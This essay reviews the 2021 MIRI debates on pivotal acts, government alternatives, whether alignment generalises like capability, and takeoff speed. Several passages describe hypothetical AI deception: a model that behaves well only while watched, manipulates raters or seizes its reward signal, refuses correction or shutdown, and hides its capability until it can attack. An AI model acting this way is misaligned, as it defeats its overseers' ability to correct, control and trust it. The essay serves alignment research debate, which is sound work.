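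Yudkowsky wants the sufficiently powerful act that is easiest to carry out safely. He offers melting all the GPUs as an illustration, not a plan, and other acts would be easier to do safely. The tiny machines that would do the melting would replicate themselves in the complicated real world, and the AI's designers would have to get a huge number of details right for the machines to destroy GPUs and do nothing else. The example indicates how much power is needed, and it is about as far outside acceptable politics as the act he actually has in mind.

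He doesn't name the act he does have in mind, so readers cannot check whether it would need an AI that powerful. The example also confused some of them. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why such machines should be harder to align than a self-driving car, since their makers could give them simple rules and restrict what they use to replicate. Another explained that the difficult part is aligning the AI that designs the machines.

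A LessWrong commenter complained that Yudkowsky used the term "pivotal act" constantly, never defined it, and brought it up when Ngo was asking about something else. The complaint about the definition is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky describes the kind of act he means at some length before he first uses the name, though he doesn't present the description as a definition. Someone replied with a glossary entry that defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, which is much broader than Yudkowsky's meaning in the log.

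The same reply explained why Yudkowsky kept returning to the term. His argument compares the level of ability at which an AI starts pursuing goals in the real world with the level that a pivotal act requires. If the first is far above the second, people can perform the act with a harmless system and mostly need not worry. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. If the first level is below the second, every system strong enough to help is already dangerous. The claim that strong planners are dangerous by default concerns only the first level, so someone could fully accept it and still be optimistic about the second.

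### Alignment research as a pivotal act

Ngo's first suggestion was to use AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Although the output would be research, Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than designing tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought that if people could trust an AI with that work, they should first use it for a different pivotal act that required less alignment. In the second session, he said that the only decisive thing he could imagine from an AI barely smarter than a human was building a fully aligned AI, and that an AI people could trust with that job would have to be fully aligned already.

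This reply is strongest against an AI that does all the alignment research by itself. Ngo also thought that people could fill in the gaps for less general systems, so a person and a limited AI together might achieve much more than the AI could alone. Yudkowsky's circularity argument is weaker against such a partnership, because the people would supply some of the judgment. He and Ngo did not work out how much judgment the people would have to supply.

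During a break in the first session, Soares suggested that one crux might be whether a system capable of a pivotal act would, by default, use its outputs to steer the future. Ngo agreed that this was a crux for alignment research and perhaps for some other acts, but not for all of them, and not necessarily for most. So he was already considering ways of ending the danger that might not depend on the argument about planning.

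Yudkowsky was willing to concede a lot about the safety of AIs that couldn't perform a pivotal act. He agreed that an AI that only analyses data from a particle collider it didn't build or run would be safer than one that actively does science. But he saw no pivotal act that such an AI could perform, so he asked Ngo whether the question was much of a crux. He applied the same test in his comments on a document Ngo wrote later, adding that molecular machinery, unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, could lead to a pivotal act.

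He also named one discovery that could change his mind. If designing molecular machines turned out to require the same kind of thinking as predicting protein shapes, Yudkowsky told Ngo, people could perhaps design them with an AlphaFold 3 that was as safe as AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-shape predictor at the time. A narrow tool would then be enough for a pivotal act. He didn't expect this, but he counted it among the more plausible "miracles" that one could specify in advance. When Ngo asked what the relevant differences between the two tasks were, Yudkowsky said only that anyone with a specific model of why no system can design molecular machines yet would know that the tasks differ. Readers without such a model have little basis for judging what may be the most concrete crux he offered.

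In his notes of 12 September, Soares guessed that he and Ngo disagreed mainly about how much could be achieved with plans like those a language model produces, and less about which acts would end the danger. That guess fits Ngo's proposal about alignment research, but it fits less well with the alternatives Ngo had raised four days earlier, which rely largely on governments.

### Whether Ngo accepted the premise

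Alexander says that Yudkowsky set out the need for a pivotal act without much pushback from Ngo. This is accurate for the opening exchange, in which Ngo responded by proposing an act of his own. About three hours later, though, Ngo objected that the "pivotal act" framing "builds in doom by default". Yudkowsky offered to discuss this if Ngo thought it was a crux, and said it was probably a big crux for him, since many people are optimistic only because they suppose that something less dangerous could save the world. Ngo agreed to work within the framing "for current purposes", and they moved on to how minds work.

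Ngo also imagined the period after the first AGI differently. He expected people to use such systems first to create great wealth and make scientific advances, in a world that had begun to take AGI much more seriously. They would also produce a lot of training data that rewards AI for following instructions. Yudkowsky thought AI would probably stay near the human level for less than five years before someone could scale it up to a lethal level. Ngo said he was quite uncertain about how long this period would last and about the geopolitics.

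On 8 September, Ngo mentioned two more pivotal acts from an earlier document of his. In the first, AI would help monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint one without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. The second was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to make the main decision-makers slow progress. Yudkowsky answered that countries would not agree to monitoring strict enough to work, and that the AI contributed little to the plan anyway. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he called about the worst area to try to align an AI in.

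That last answer is too quick, because Ngo's list included demonstrations and proofs, and people can check a demonstration in ways they can't check a clever speech. An AI caught deceiving its developers in a controlled test might alarm a government even if it were not good at persuasion. Ngo did not press the point. He said that he and Yudkowsky could contribute more on how minds work than on geopolitics, and that someone else arguing his side might have much more to say about geopolitics, which he was reluctant to make claims about in public. The lack of pushback that Alexander noticed was therefore partly a decision about what to discuss, and is only weak evidence that Ngo agreed.

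### What governments might do instead

Ngo addressed the question in detail in his document of 25 September, where he proposed measuring each way of reducing the risk by how much "competent power" governments would have to apply. His scale rose from the ban on chemical and biological weapons through the response to COVID, nuclear non-proliferation, the International Space Station, climate change and the Apollo programme to the two world wars. By his figures, Apollo cost $156 billion in 2019 dollars and employed 400,000 people at its peak.

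He then placed three measures on the scale, calling the results wild speculation. He thought the United States and China could prevent any other country from becoming a leader in AI with about as much effort as banning chemical and biological weapons. He thought enforcing a ban on AI above a certain level of autonomy would take about as much effort as the fight against climate change, and a joint AGI project about as much as the Apollo program. He cited reports that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had come close to accepting American offers of a joint Moon mission.

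Yudkowsky rejected the first estimate outright, because few people liked or profited from chemical weapons, whereas many companies and countries profit from AI. He thought shutting down chip factories and computing clusters in allied countries would require credible threats of military force and an effort closer to that of the First World War. He also found it odd that Ngo ranked the joint project as the hardest of the three, since two countries could agree to it without imposing anything on other countries.

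Carl Shulman, another participant, agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than a chemical weapons ban, but pointed out that governments have an advantage if AGI needs large amounts of computing power, because the whole world depends on a single supply chain for the most advanced chips. That chain relies on the Dutch company ASML, whose most advanced chipmaking machines have over 100,000 parts each. This argument partly persuaded Yudkowsky, who had conceded by 4 October that controlling AI chips might take only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War, rather than the Second, as he had previously thought. He and Shulman then agreed that if ASML's capacity disappeared, two years would be too short for the world to rebuild it and ten years would be enough.

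Those estimates allow for delays longer than the window Yudkowsky had started with, but someone would still have to deal with the chips that already exist. Yudkowsky commented that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would begin to gain significant time, but that governments would not come close to making such an effort before the world ended.

Ngo expected governments and wider society to put in as much competent effort as they had against COVID, and possibly, but probably not, as much as against climate change. On his own scale, that would cover the first of his three measures and probably neither of the others. He concluded that he had started the debate too optimistic about governance. Although he found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected, he ended up thinking the risk from AI was higher than he had before. Governance changed his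 mind more than consequentialism did, even though he and Yudkowsky had mostly set it aside and debated consequentialism for hours. That makes governance a better candidate for Ngo's crux than the first log suggests.

### Pivotal acts in a gradual takeoff

The LessWrong commenter Raemon pointed out that a gradual takeoff, which people usually associate with optimism, makes a planned pivotal act harder because the strategic situation keeps changing. If a developer chooses an act while it is two years ahead of its rivals, then by the time its AI can perform the act, the rivals may have similar systems, or a government may have taken control of the chips.

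Ngo thought most of the danger would come from AI trained to pursue long-term goals in rich environments, which he considered a long way off. He expected AI trained on more limited tasks to change the strategic situation significantly before such AI arrived. These changes could help the alternatives to a pivotal act, since governments would have more time and evidence. Ngo expected the case for alignment to become much stronger as people discovered more compelling examples of AI going wrong.

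### Critch's criticism

In April 2022, the researcher Andrew Critch attacked the idea of a pivotal act more directly in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably cause it. But he rejects the conclusion that the first developer should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. He thinks this wrongly assumes that the developer has to do everything itself. Long before it has AGI, he argues, a company will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

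Critch also argues that the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it. A company that plans to attack its competitors has to hire people willing to do so, and those people will find it hard to trust other institutions and eventually one another. Competitors who learn of the plan may fear for their physical safety and race harder to get there first. If the company obtains a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them.

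One reader replied that people favour pivotal acts because they are much more pessimistic than Critch about convincing global institutions, not because they have made a logical mistake. The reader added that telling these people humanity should do something does not give them a plan, and called the disagreement about institutions the biggest crux. Ngo and Yudkowsky had differed on the same point when they discussed monitoring and demonstrations.

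By June, Yudkowsky had set out his premise more fully in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that no weak pivotal act exists. Such an act would have to be possible for an AI too weak to be dangerous, yet still stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be something people cannot already do without AI.

Critch agreed but drew a different lesson. He reasoned that if any single act that is strong enough must also be unsafe, no single actor should attempt one. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many institutions could bring about the same result step by step. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down hardware running rogue AI. Different states and companies would design and install the parts. Critch argued that this would be safer and more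 practical than one laboratory acting alone, though he did not claim that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such plans are frightening, and that a proposal can seem less frightening just because it is vague. Another reader asked whether a system based in the United States would fire on a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia.

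These are serious objections to the immune system, because spreading the work among many institutions does not remove the coercion. They do little to weaken Critch's other claim, because even if every effective plan involves force, it may still matter a great deal whether a private laboratory or a group of governments prepares to use it. Another defender of pivotal acts welcomed the idea of a distributed process and objected only to treating the concept of a pivotal act as socially unacceptable.

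Another LessWrong comment identified an assumption beneath the whole exchange, that attackers have an advantage over defenders. Because of this advantage, the commenter argued, developers would need to perform a pivotal act immediately even if they could align AI as powerful as the strongest unaligned systems. A reader of Critch's first post had questioned the assumption, suggesting that safe AI could deploy vaccines, deter attacks or help rivals to cooperate, but later withdrew the comment. If defence is strong enough, a safe AI could protect people without shutting down anyone else's project, and Yudkowsky's premise would fail. He and Ngo hardly discussed this possibility.

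### From a pivotal act to an international halt

In 2022 Yudkowsky still based his hopes on an AI performing the pivotal act. In *AGI Ruin* he sets a very low bar for its safety, saying he would accept a powerful AGI that completed a "pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. The AGI would still have to be extremely capable, even if it was far from perfectly aligned.

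In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead ask governments to agree to a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and to monitor the computing power it would require. Neither their argument that superintelligence would kill everyone nor their proposed halt depends on a pivotal act. The halt would serve the same purpose as a pivotal act, which is to stop anyone from building a system that destroys the world, but governments would not need a powerful AI to carry it out.

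This brings their policy closer to the measures Ngo listed in 2021 than to the plan Yudkowsky was defending then, but they may not have come to share Ngo's view of the risk or become hopeful about governments. Herd, who does not speak for MIRI, writes in his LessWrong notes, *Seth Herd's Shortform*, that the institute's staff expect their attempt to stop AGI research to fail and consider it merely the least hopeless strategy available. During a halt, a weak AI would not need to defeat every rival project to be useful, so Yudkowsky's 2021 reason for dismissing systems that only prove theorems or analyse data would not apply.

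## What did Rohin Shah think remained in dispute?

A central disagreement between Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky was how likely a powerful planner would be to pursue the wrong goal, a question that an international halt would postpone. Ngo had spent most of his time doubting that a useful AI must be such a planner, but Shah largely accepted that it must. Shah explained why he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky in a draft of his newsletter, argued about his reasons with Yudkowsky on three days in November 2021, and published them almost unchanged the following January.

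### How much Shah granted

In issue 171 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah says he is in "violent agreement" with much of Yudkowsky's case. He agrees that consequentialist reasoning is a major source of danger, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will end up building AI systems that produce such plans.

In the chats, Yudkowsky described a scaled-up version of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained on video games, text, puzzles and robot tasks. It would learn that people affect some of its tasks and start manipulating those people, much as it had learned to deal with the enemies in *Super Mario Bros*. Shah wasn't sure this would happen as quickly as Yudkowsky believed, but he thought it would happen eventually and didn't see it as a crux.

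On 13 November Shah said he would be very pessimistic if he believed three things: that superintelligence is coming soon, that it pursues a misaligned goal by default, and that people have no technical way of preventing this and no realistic prospect of finding one. He did not believe the second or the third.

Shah gives three reasons in the newsletter for his relative optimism. He thinks some safety measures that would eventually fail may work for long enough, and that an AI's planning may serve an acceptable goal even if its developers make little effort to align it. He describes both possibilities as only "non-trivially probable". He also expects people to coordinate to some extent to avoid the riskiest projects.

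### Measures that buy time

Shah's first reason depends on when a safety measure fails. He gives the example of an AI that writes plans for people to carry out. If it has a bad goal, it can cause extinction only through a plan so complicated that the people following it don't realise what it will do. An AI that could think of a fatal plan but couldn't disguise it would therefore be less dangerous than one that acted on its own.

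Suppose, on an arbitrary scale of capability, that a misaligned AI acting alone can kill everyone once it reaches 50, and that a pivotal act requires 60. Any AI strong enough for the act is then also strong enough to kill everyone. If people read every plan before it is carried out, the AI might need to reach 65 to get a fatal plan past them. Developers could then perform the act with an AI between 60 and 65, even though reading the plans fails above 65 and so doesn't solve alignment.

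Yudkowsky objects that the two thresholds are not independent. A plan for building molecular machines might contain megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and he argues that no human could check what they all do. He thinks an AI whose plans are simple enough to be harmless in human hands is no more useful than a rock. In the illustration, anything that raises the 50 to 65 would also raise the 60. Neither man could measure the thresholds. Shah's claim is easier to defend because it requires only a reasonable chance of a gap between them, while Yudkowsky's confidence requires that there almost certainly isn't one.

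A later post on Alexander's blog, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, gives one reason why useful AI might achieve a great deal before a hostile AI of similar ability could succeed on its own. An AI that wants to kill everyone has to invent its weapons in secret, before people notice and shut it off. AIs that work on alignment or on defences against those weapons get as much computing power as they want, all the relevant data, and human researchers to run experiments for them.

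### What help from AI would look like

Shah wrote in the newsletter that he wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on whether an AI that is not yet frightening could improve alignment research, because this seemed to be a major crux. He expected an AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amount to planning, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If the change is gradual, developers may have useful but not yet lethal systems for a long time.

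When Yudkowsky read this in the draft, he asked what such help could look like concretely. Shah suggested three tools in his first chat with Yudkowsky, on 6 November. The first would label a neural network's internal parts in terms people can understand. The second would rewrite the network as a readable program. The third would search for inputs that make an AI behave badly, so that developers could train it on those cases or use them to test other safety methods.

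Yudkowsky replied that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean an AI that hands over the finished theory, which would be powerful and deadly, or one that helps with literature reviews, which would be safe but too weak to matter. Shah's tools belonged to a third kind, clever uses of existing training methods, which Yudkowsky said had always been part of the plan. He expected better transparency to provide stronger evidence that an AI was planning to kill people, but no way to make it stop. He had many ideas of this sort himself and assumed that about 5% would work. Testing 60 might therefore produce three successes, which he didn't think would be enough.

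Shah pointed out that his third tool changes the AI's behaviour as well as revealing it. But he concluded that AI assistance was not the crux, since he and Yudkowsky could agree on what the tools would do and still disagree about how much they would help. The next day he named the difficulty of alignment as the crux. Soares hesitated to accept even that, because he wasn't convinced that Shah had the same problems in mind as Yudkowsky. Two months later, the newsletter still called AI assistance a major crux and didn't mention that Shah had changed his mind.

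### Why alignment might generalise less readily than capability

MIRI's index describes the final log as a discussion of why alignment might "generalize less readily than capabilities". A skill or a goal generalises if it carries over to situations unlike those in training. To make the question concrete, Shah proposed a training scheme in which an AI that has already learned from games and text replies to tweets, emails and other messages, and users say whether the replies are good.

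Yudkowsky accepted that this might work while the AI was too weak to do damage or fool the users, but he said a task that could save the world would be extremely unlike answering email. Shah answered that a difference between training and use doesn't show that anything will go wrong, since an AI trained on blue cars can drive red ones. Yudkowsky agreed that some things generalise very far, as humans evolved on the savannah and now travel in space, but he expected the AI's planning to generalise and its corrigibility to fail.

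One reason for this asymmetry, according to Soares, is that hard problems of every kind reward the same useful patterns of thought, so training constantly teaches those patterns. But the problems don't contain the values that people want the AI to serve. For example, a bridge can collapse because an engineer miscalculated its load, but not because it was built for a bad purpose. Shah replied that internet text contains a lot of information about human values, and that training on human feedback comes fairly close to training on the values themselves.

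Yudkowsky gave his own main reasons in a message he wrote after the last chat, because he did not want the log to end with a major question unanswered. The first is a lesson he draws from evolution, that training for one objective can produce a mind that pursues others that merely coincided with it. He had described to Shah how this might happen in a system trained to predict text. A small AI might have 66 separate goals that together lead it to predict well. As it grew, these could combine into a single goal other than good prediction, which it could best achieve by transforming the universe. It would keep predicting well as long as it expected people to check.

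His second reason is that when people rate events as good or bad, their ratings reflect their biases as well as their values. An AI that learned exactly what produces the ratings would learn those biases too. It would also correctly conclude that it could get higher ratings by manipulating the raters or taking physical control of the rating signal. More data would not fix this, because the AI would already understand what it was being asked to maximise. So Yudkowsky thinks training can be fatal whether the AI fails to learn the objective or learns it perfectly.

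Shah had answered parts of both arguments before Yudkowsky wrote this message. He knew of about five contrived cases in which a system learns something other than the rule behind its feedback. But he thought an AGI would already understand human concepts from its earlier training, and that it would not be very shocking if further training connected its behaviour to the right ones. He would not have predicted this of GPT-3, which lacked those concepts.

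To address the problem of faulty raters, Shah suggested that a person and an AI together supervise another AI, so that the supervisor is always more intelligent than the AI it supervises. In one version, called debate, two copies of an AI argue for different answers, and a human judge rewards the better one. Developers would start with mathematical proofs and factual questions and work up to plans for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky asked what the judge should do if each AI said the other's plan was murderous. Shah replied that if the training had generalised perfectly, arguments that people could follow would justify the right plan.

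They didn't get much further with this, because Yudkowsky did not believe models trained on text would learn to do engineering as well as a smart human before some other kind of AI ended the world. Shah thought they would learn it eventually, though he agreed that the simplest version of debate would be too inefficient to compete. They moved from arguing about whether debate is safe to arguing about whether it can produce a capable enough AI, and left the first question open.

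### A helpful planner in an unfamiliar situation

Suppose developers train an AI to write plans for hospitals, such as staff rotas and vaccine delivery schedules. Doctors rate the plans accurately because they understand the work. A government then asks the AI to design a molecular machine that will stop an epidemic and to plan its release. Nobody can tell from the design what the machine will do.

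Yudkowsky thinks the AI's ability to find steps that work will carry over to the molecular machine, because a design that gets the chemistry wrong will fail whatever its purpose, but the AI's helpfulness may not carry over. Good rotas both helped the hospital and pleased the doctors, so the ratings could not teach the AI to care about one more than the other. A molecular machine could do one without the other. An AI that acquired some other goal during training may design a machine that serves that goal. An AI that cares about the ratings themselves may design one that looks excellent to the officials but does something else, if that is the surest way to a high score.

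In Shah's view, the AI already has a concept of helping patients because it has read a great deal about medicine and what people want from medicine. The rota training may have directed its planning at helping patients, in which case it will honestly try to stop the epidemic. Shah said he could neither prove that his example was unsafe nor strongly believe that it was safe. The developers could improve their chances by having a second AI criticise the design, looking inside the first AI for signs of deception, and searching beforehand for requests that make it write harmful plans.

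Both men would expect the AI to write good rotas, so a long record of good rotas does little to settle which of them is right.

### What weaker systems can teach

Shah suggested that the crux might be how much people can learn before the attempt that matters. He thought people would clearly die if they built a superintelligence that they couldn't control and had failed to align. But he mostly rejected the stronger claim that people can learn almost nothing about that situation from experience with controllable systems. If Yudkowsky and Soares believed the stronger claim, he said, that would explain much of their confidence.

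He could think of three arguments for it. Weaker systems might respond well to alignment methods only because they lack the core of general intelligence. They might already be misaligned and behave well only until they can safely stop. Or a fast takeoff might leave little time to study the most advanced systems that are still safe.

Yudkowsky accepted that early failures can teach something. The researchers who met at Dartmouth in the 1950s hoped to make major progress on AI in a summer, and their failure taught them that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to build AGI a year or two later. He also compared alignment to rocketry, where the forces are so large relative to the strength of the materials that an engineer's mistakes usually make the rocket explode and rarely make it work better than planned.

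The rocket comparison supports pessimism about any single untested design, but rocket engineers also learn from failures that don't kill everyone, and Shah expected alignment researchers to do the same. He often agreed with Yudkowsky that to *guarantee* safety, researchers would have to solve a given problem, but he didn't think leaving it unsolved made death nearly certain.

The two also differed about when the first fatal failure would come. Yudkowsky argued that developers can't teach a superintelligence to make safe molecular machines by rating its designs, because the first design would kill the raters. In MIRI's March 2022 question session, Shah said that if an AI catastrophe happens, there is about a 95% chance that it will come only after deployment. He expected developers to monitor systems more closely during training, and systems to do far more of their work after release. If he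 is right, developers could at least finish training and testing a system before it could kill anyone, although an AI that was waiting for an opportunity to do harm might pass their tests.

### Where each thought the other had missed the point

The longest misunderstanding was about corrigibility. Shah argued that it need not conflict with powerful planning, and cited cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as an example. In CIRL, an AI is uncertain what people want and learns it from their behaviour. While it is unsure, it asks questions and avoids irreversible actions. Yudkowsky replied that once the AI had learned enough, it would stop letting people correct it or shut it down. Its refusal would be harmless if it had learned the right goal, but nobody knows how to ensure that.

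Yudkowsky had introduced the term corrigibility for the properties that stop an AI from wanting to kill its makers when they have built it wrong. Shah had been using it for the process by which an AI finds out what people want. Once they had cleared up this difference in meaning, everyone agreed that a coherent planner could have the goal of learning what is good. Soares said the hard part was getting a powerful AI to pursue that goal, or any other goal its makers chose.

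Shah then asked whether a more intelligent human could write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens free to correct it. Soares and Yudkowsky both said they could do this but wouldn't want to. Shah took this to mean that the danger comes from the planner's motives. He realised he had misunderstood Yudkowsky's remark that a plan is dangerous in itself. He had thought it applied even to a plan from a well-motivated source.

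Shah made his main complaint at the end of the last chat. When he asked why an AI would have a misaligned goal, Yudkowsky often described how an AI with such a goal would use its abilities to kill people. Shah called this circular because it assumed the misaligned goal he had asked Yudkowsky to explain. Yudkowsky thought Shah was assuming the difficulty away. He compared optimists to alchemists who hope to combine the best properties of gold, steel and living flesh in one metal without knowing what structure produces each property.

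Shah's complaint was fair at that point. Yudkowsky later answered it by giving two ways training could produce a bad goal, and the log contains no reply from Shah. But Shah had already listed similar arguments in his complaint and said he understood them without necessarily agreeing. Yudkowsky's message explains where a bad goal might come from but gives little reason to think one is almost inevitable.

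In the question session, Shah said that he was reasoning from what developers select for during training, not combining whatever properties he liked. He thought apparently difficult combinations sometimes turn out to be easy. People had expected OpenAI's system to need special methods for long-term planning, teamwork and several other skills to play the video game *Dota 2* well, but a standard training method with some adjustments was enough. Another participant, Matthew Gray, gave cultured meat as an example of properties that are hard to combine, because a larger tank improves some measures and a smaller tank improves others. Both examples are about capability, so neither settles whether training that produces a powerful planner will also give it a good goal.

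### How this differs from the crux about planning

Shah mostly accepted that a useful AI must plan, but he doubted that its planning would serve the wrong goal.

Both questions bear on corrigibility, because Yudkowsky argues that powerful planning makes an AI less likely to accept correction. On 13 November Shah said he was relatively optimistic mainly because he doubted that an AGI must be so coherent that corrigibility fails. His "violent agreement" about planning covered the claim that important plans require reasoning about consequences, but not the claim that this reasoning has to be as consistent as Yudkowsky thinks.

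When someone asked him about pivotal acts in the question session, Shah said his usual plan was to find a cheap way of aligning AI, get everyone to use it, and rely on regulation to deal with anyone who didn't. He thought the crux between him and Yudkowsky was whether such a method is possible. He also thought it mattered, though less, whether many aligned AIs could defend people against one hostile AI.

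Alexander's review of the Ngo debate lists catastrophic malfunction by default as a shared assumption. Shah disputes something close to that assumption when he says that an AI might acquire a good enough goal without much work on alignment. Alexander's GPT-∞ example is closer to this question, but it concerns how a predictor might become an agent, whereas Shah's doubt is about which goal an agent would have. Alexander's review of the Christiano debate is about the speed of progress. Alexander took up this question later, in the chat published as Alexander and Yudkowsky, where they discussed how hard it is to give an AGI the right goals.

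## Will AI capability jump or climb?

Shah was optimistic partly because he expected developers to have time to learn from weaker AI systems, which a sudden leap in capability would deny them. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated how likely such a leap is. Yudkowsky had argued about the same question in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to transform the world over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky thought the change would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on the starting point. In his Astral Codex Ten review of the later debate, Alexander presents Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradual change.

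Alexander writes that if AI improves gradually, people will see the danger coming, and they can test systems slightly below human level and involve governments. But many companies and countries will be competing, and nobody will control the outcome. If capability jumps, researchers must work out a theory of alignment in advance, without trial and error, though whoever builds the first such AI could decide a great deal alone. Alexander concludes that the slower a takeoff people expect, the more they should work on influencing governments and companies, and the less on settling every technical detail beforehand.

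### Christiano's test

Christiano predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If output doubles in T years, it grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 each year, which gives these rates:

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly today's rate) | 3% |
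| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

He reasons that whenever people can build something powerful, they could probably have built a slightly worse but still very useful version a little earlier. He therefore expects AI that makes the economy grow by 50% a year to come before AI that makes it grow by 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades.

This is slow only compared with what Yudkowsky expects. AI Impacts cites the definitions in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate on that scale. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Tom Davidson, who modeled such a takeoff, considers the word "slow" a mistake. Davidson predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20%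 of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that much more capable systems will follow within another year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

A comment on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple case that passes Christiano's test. Suppose AI can replace human workers completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the economy develops like this:

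| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output grows by 98% between years 0 and 4, and ordinary growth in human output would push that past 100%. The economy therefore doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, even though AI goes from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the economy would grow by only about 50% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast, though people living through it might hardly notice the difference from the slow one.

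Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description of the fast view, in which growth accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping in between. He expects growth to stay at around 5% and then everyone to die within seconds. He said that if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling of output, he would happily argue that no four-year doubling will come before it.

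World output is also an imperfect measure of what AI can do. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that statisticians measure output with a basket of goods, and that AI may make some of those goods much cheaper and leave others almost unchanged. If half the spending on the basket goes to goods that become ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55% of what it did. If those goods become ten thousand times cheaper, it still costs just over 50%, so a thousandfold difference in what AI has achieved barely changes the total. Another LessWrong writer argued that people could lose control of the future before AI speeds up economic growth at all, and that this order is more likely than the reverse.

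### Why economic growth might not show the progress

Alexander divides Yudkowsky's doubts about the test into two contingent disagreements and two fundamental ones. The contingent disagreements are about whether a smooth rise in AI's abilities would appear in economic statistics. The fundamental ones are about whether the rise would be smooth.

Regulation is one reason why large economic gains from AI might not appear before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky has said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. Selling the car requires government approval, which an AI would not need to destroy the world. He told Christiano that people can already design a vaccine in a day but then need much longer to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change little. Similarly, laws already prevent people from building houses they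 know how to build.

Christiano replied that explosive growth would begin outside housing and medicine. He expected it in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, computer chips and data centres, and thought it unlikely that every country would obstruct all of these. Cotra added that many uses of AI would be in research, manufacturing and logistics, where companies need little permission to change their methods. These are good replies to the claim that AI cannot affect output before the end, but they don't show that there will be enough time for output to double. Yudkowsky conceded that if the whole process of making chips absorbed much more AI work without running into other bottlenecks, that would be a more important part of an intelligence explosion than he usually imagined.

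The other contingent disagreement is about deception. Alexander imagines an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that can kill everyone. If it expects people to switch it off once they understand how close it is, its best strategy is to pretend to be less capable for a year. Its growth would look disappointing during that year, and the disaster would seem to come without warning. In the log, Yudkowsky argues that a small improvement in an AI's ability to hide what its actions mean produces a large change in its behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of that meaning does nothing suspicious because it would expect its operators to catch it, while one that is confident of hiding everything attacks.

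For this to happen, the AI must already want something its makers would try to stop, which Shah doubted would happen by default. It must also be able to pretend convincingly before it is capable enough to win. Yudkowsky expects weaker systems to try the same thing clumsily first, but he thinks most operators will see an AI avoiding actions that people dislike and wrongly conclude that it is well behaved.

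Toward the end of the first live debate, Christiano said his main new impression was that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to prevent sudden large profits from AI, but still predicted a sudden end of the world. Yudkowsky agreed but added that the decisive system would also be the first to reach a real core of general ability, or to pass a point where improvement sustains itself. Christiano called that the real disagreement. Alexander was therefore right to separate the two kinds, since settling every question about regulation would have resolved little of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

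### Chimpanzees, humans and overhangs

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence can cross a threshold is human evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals acquired slightly better memories or a few more instincts. Then one lineage developed language and mathematics and built spacecraft. In Alexander's retelling, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second allowed a species to take it over. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as GPT-2. Perhaps most increases of that size will bring modest improvements, and one will bring something very different.

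In the log, Yudkowsky relies more on how little evolution had to change than on the number of neurons. As in his debate with Ngo, he starts by noting that humans, whose brains were selected for making handaxes, could also build nuclear power plants. Because natural selection adds genes slowly, he argues, a few additions to an ape's brain must have produced that breadth. He concludes that some design exists from which a small step leads to very broad ability, and that AI researchers may find such a design too.

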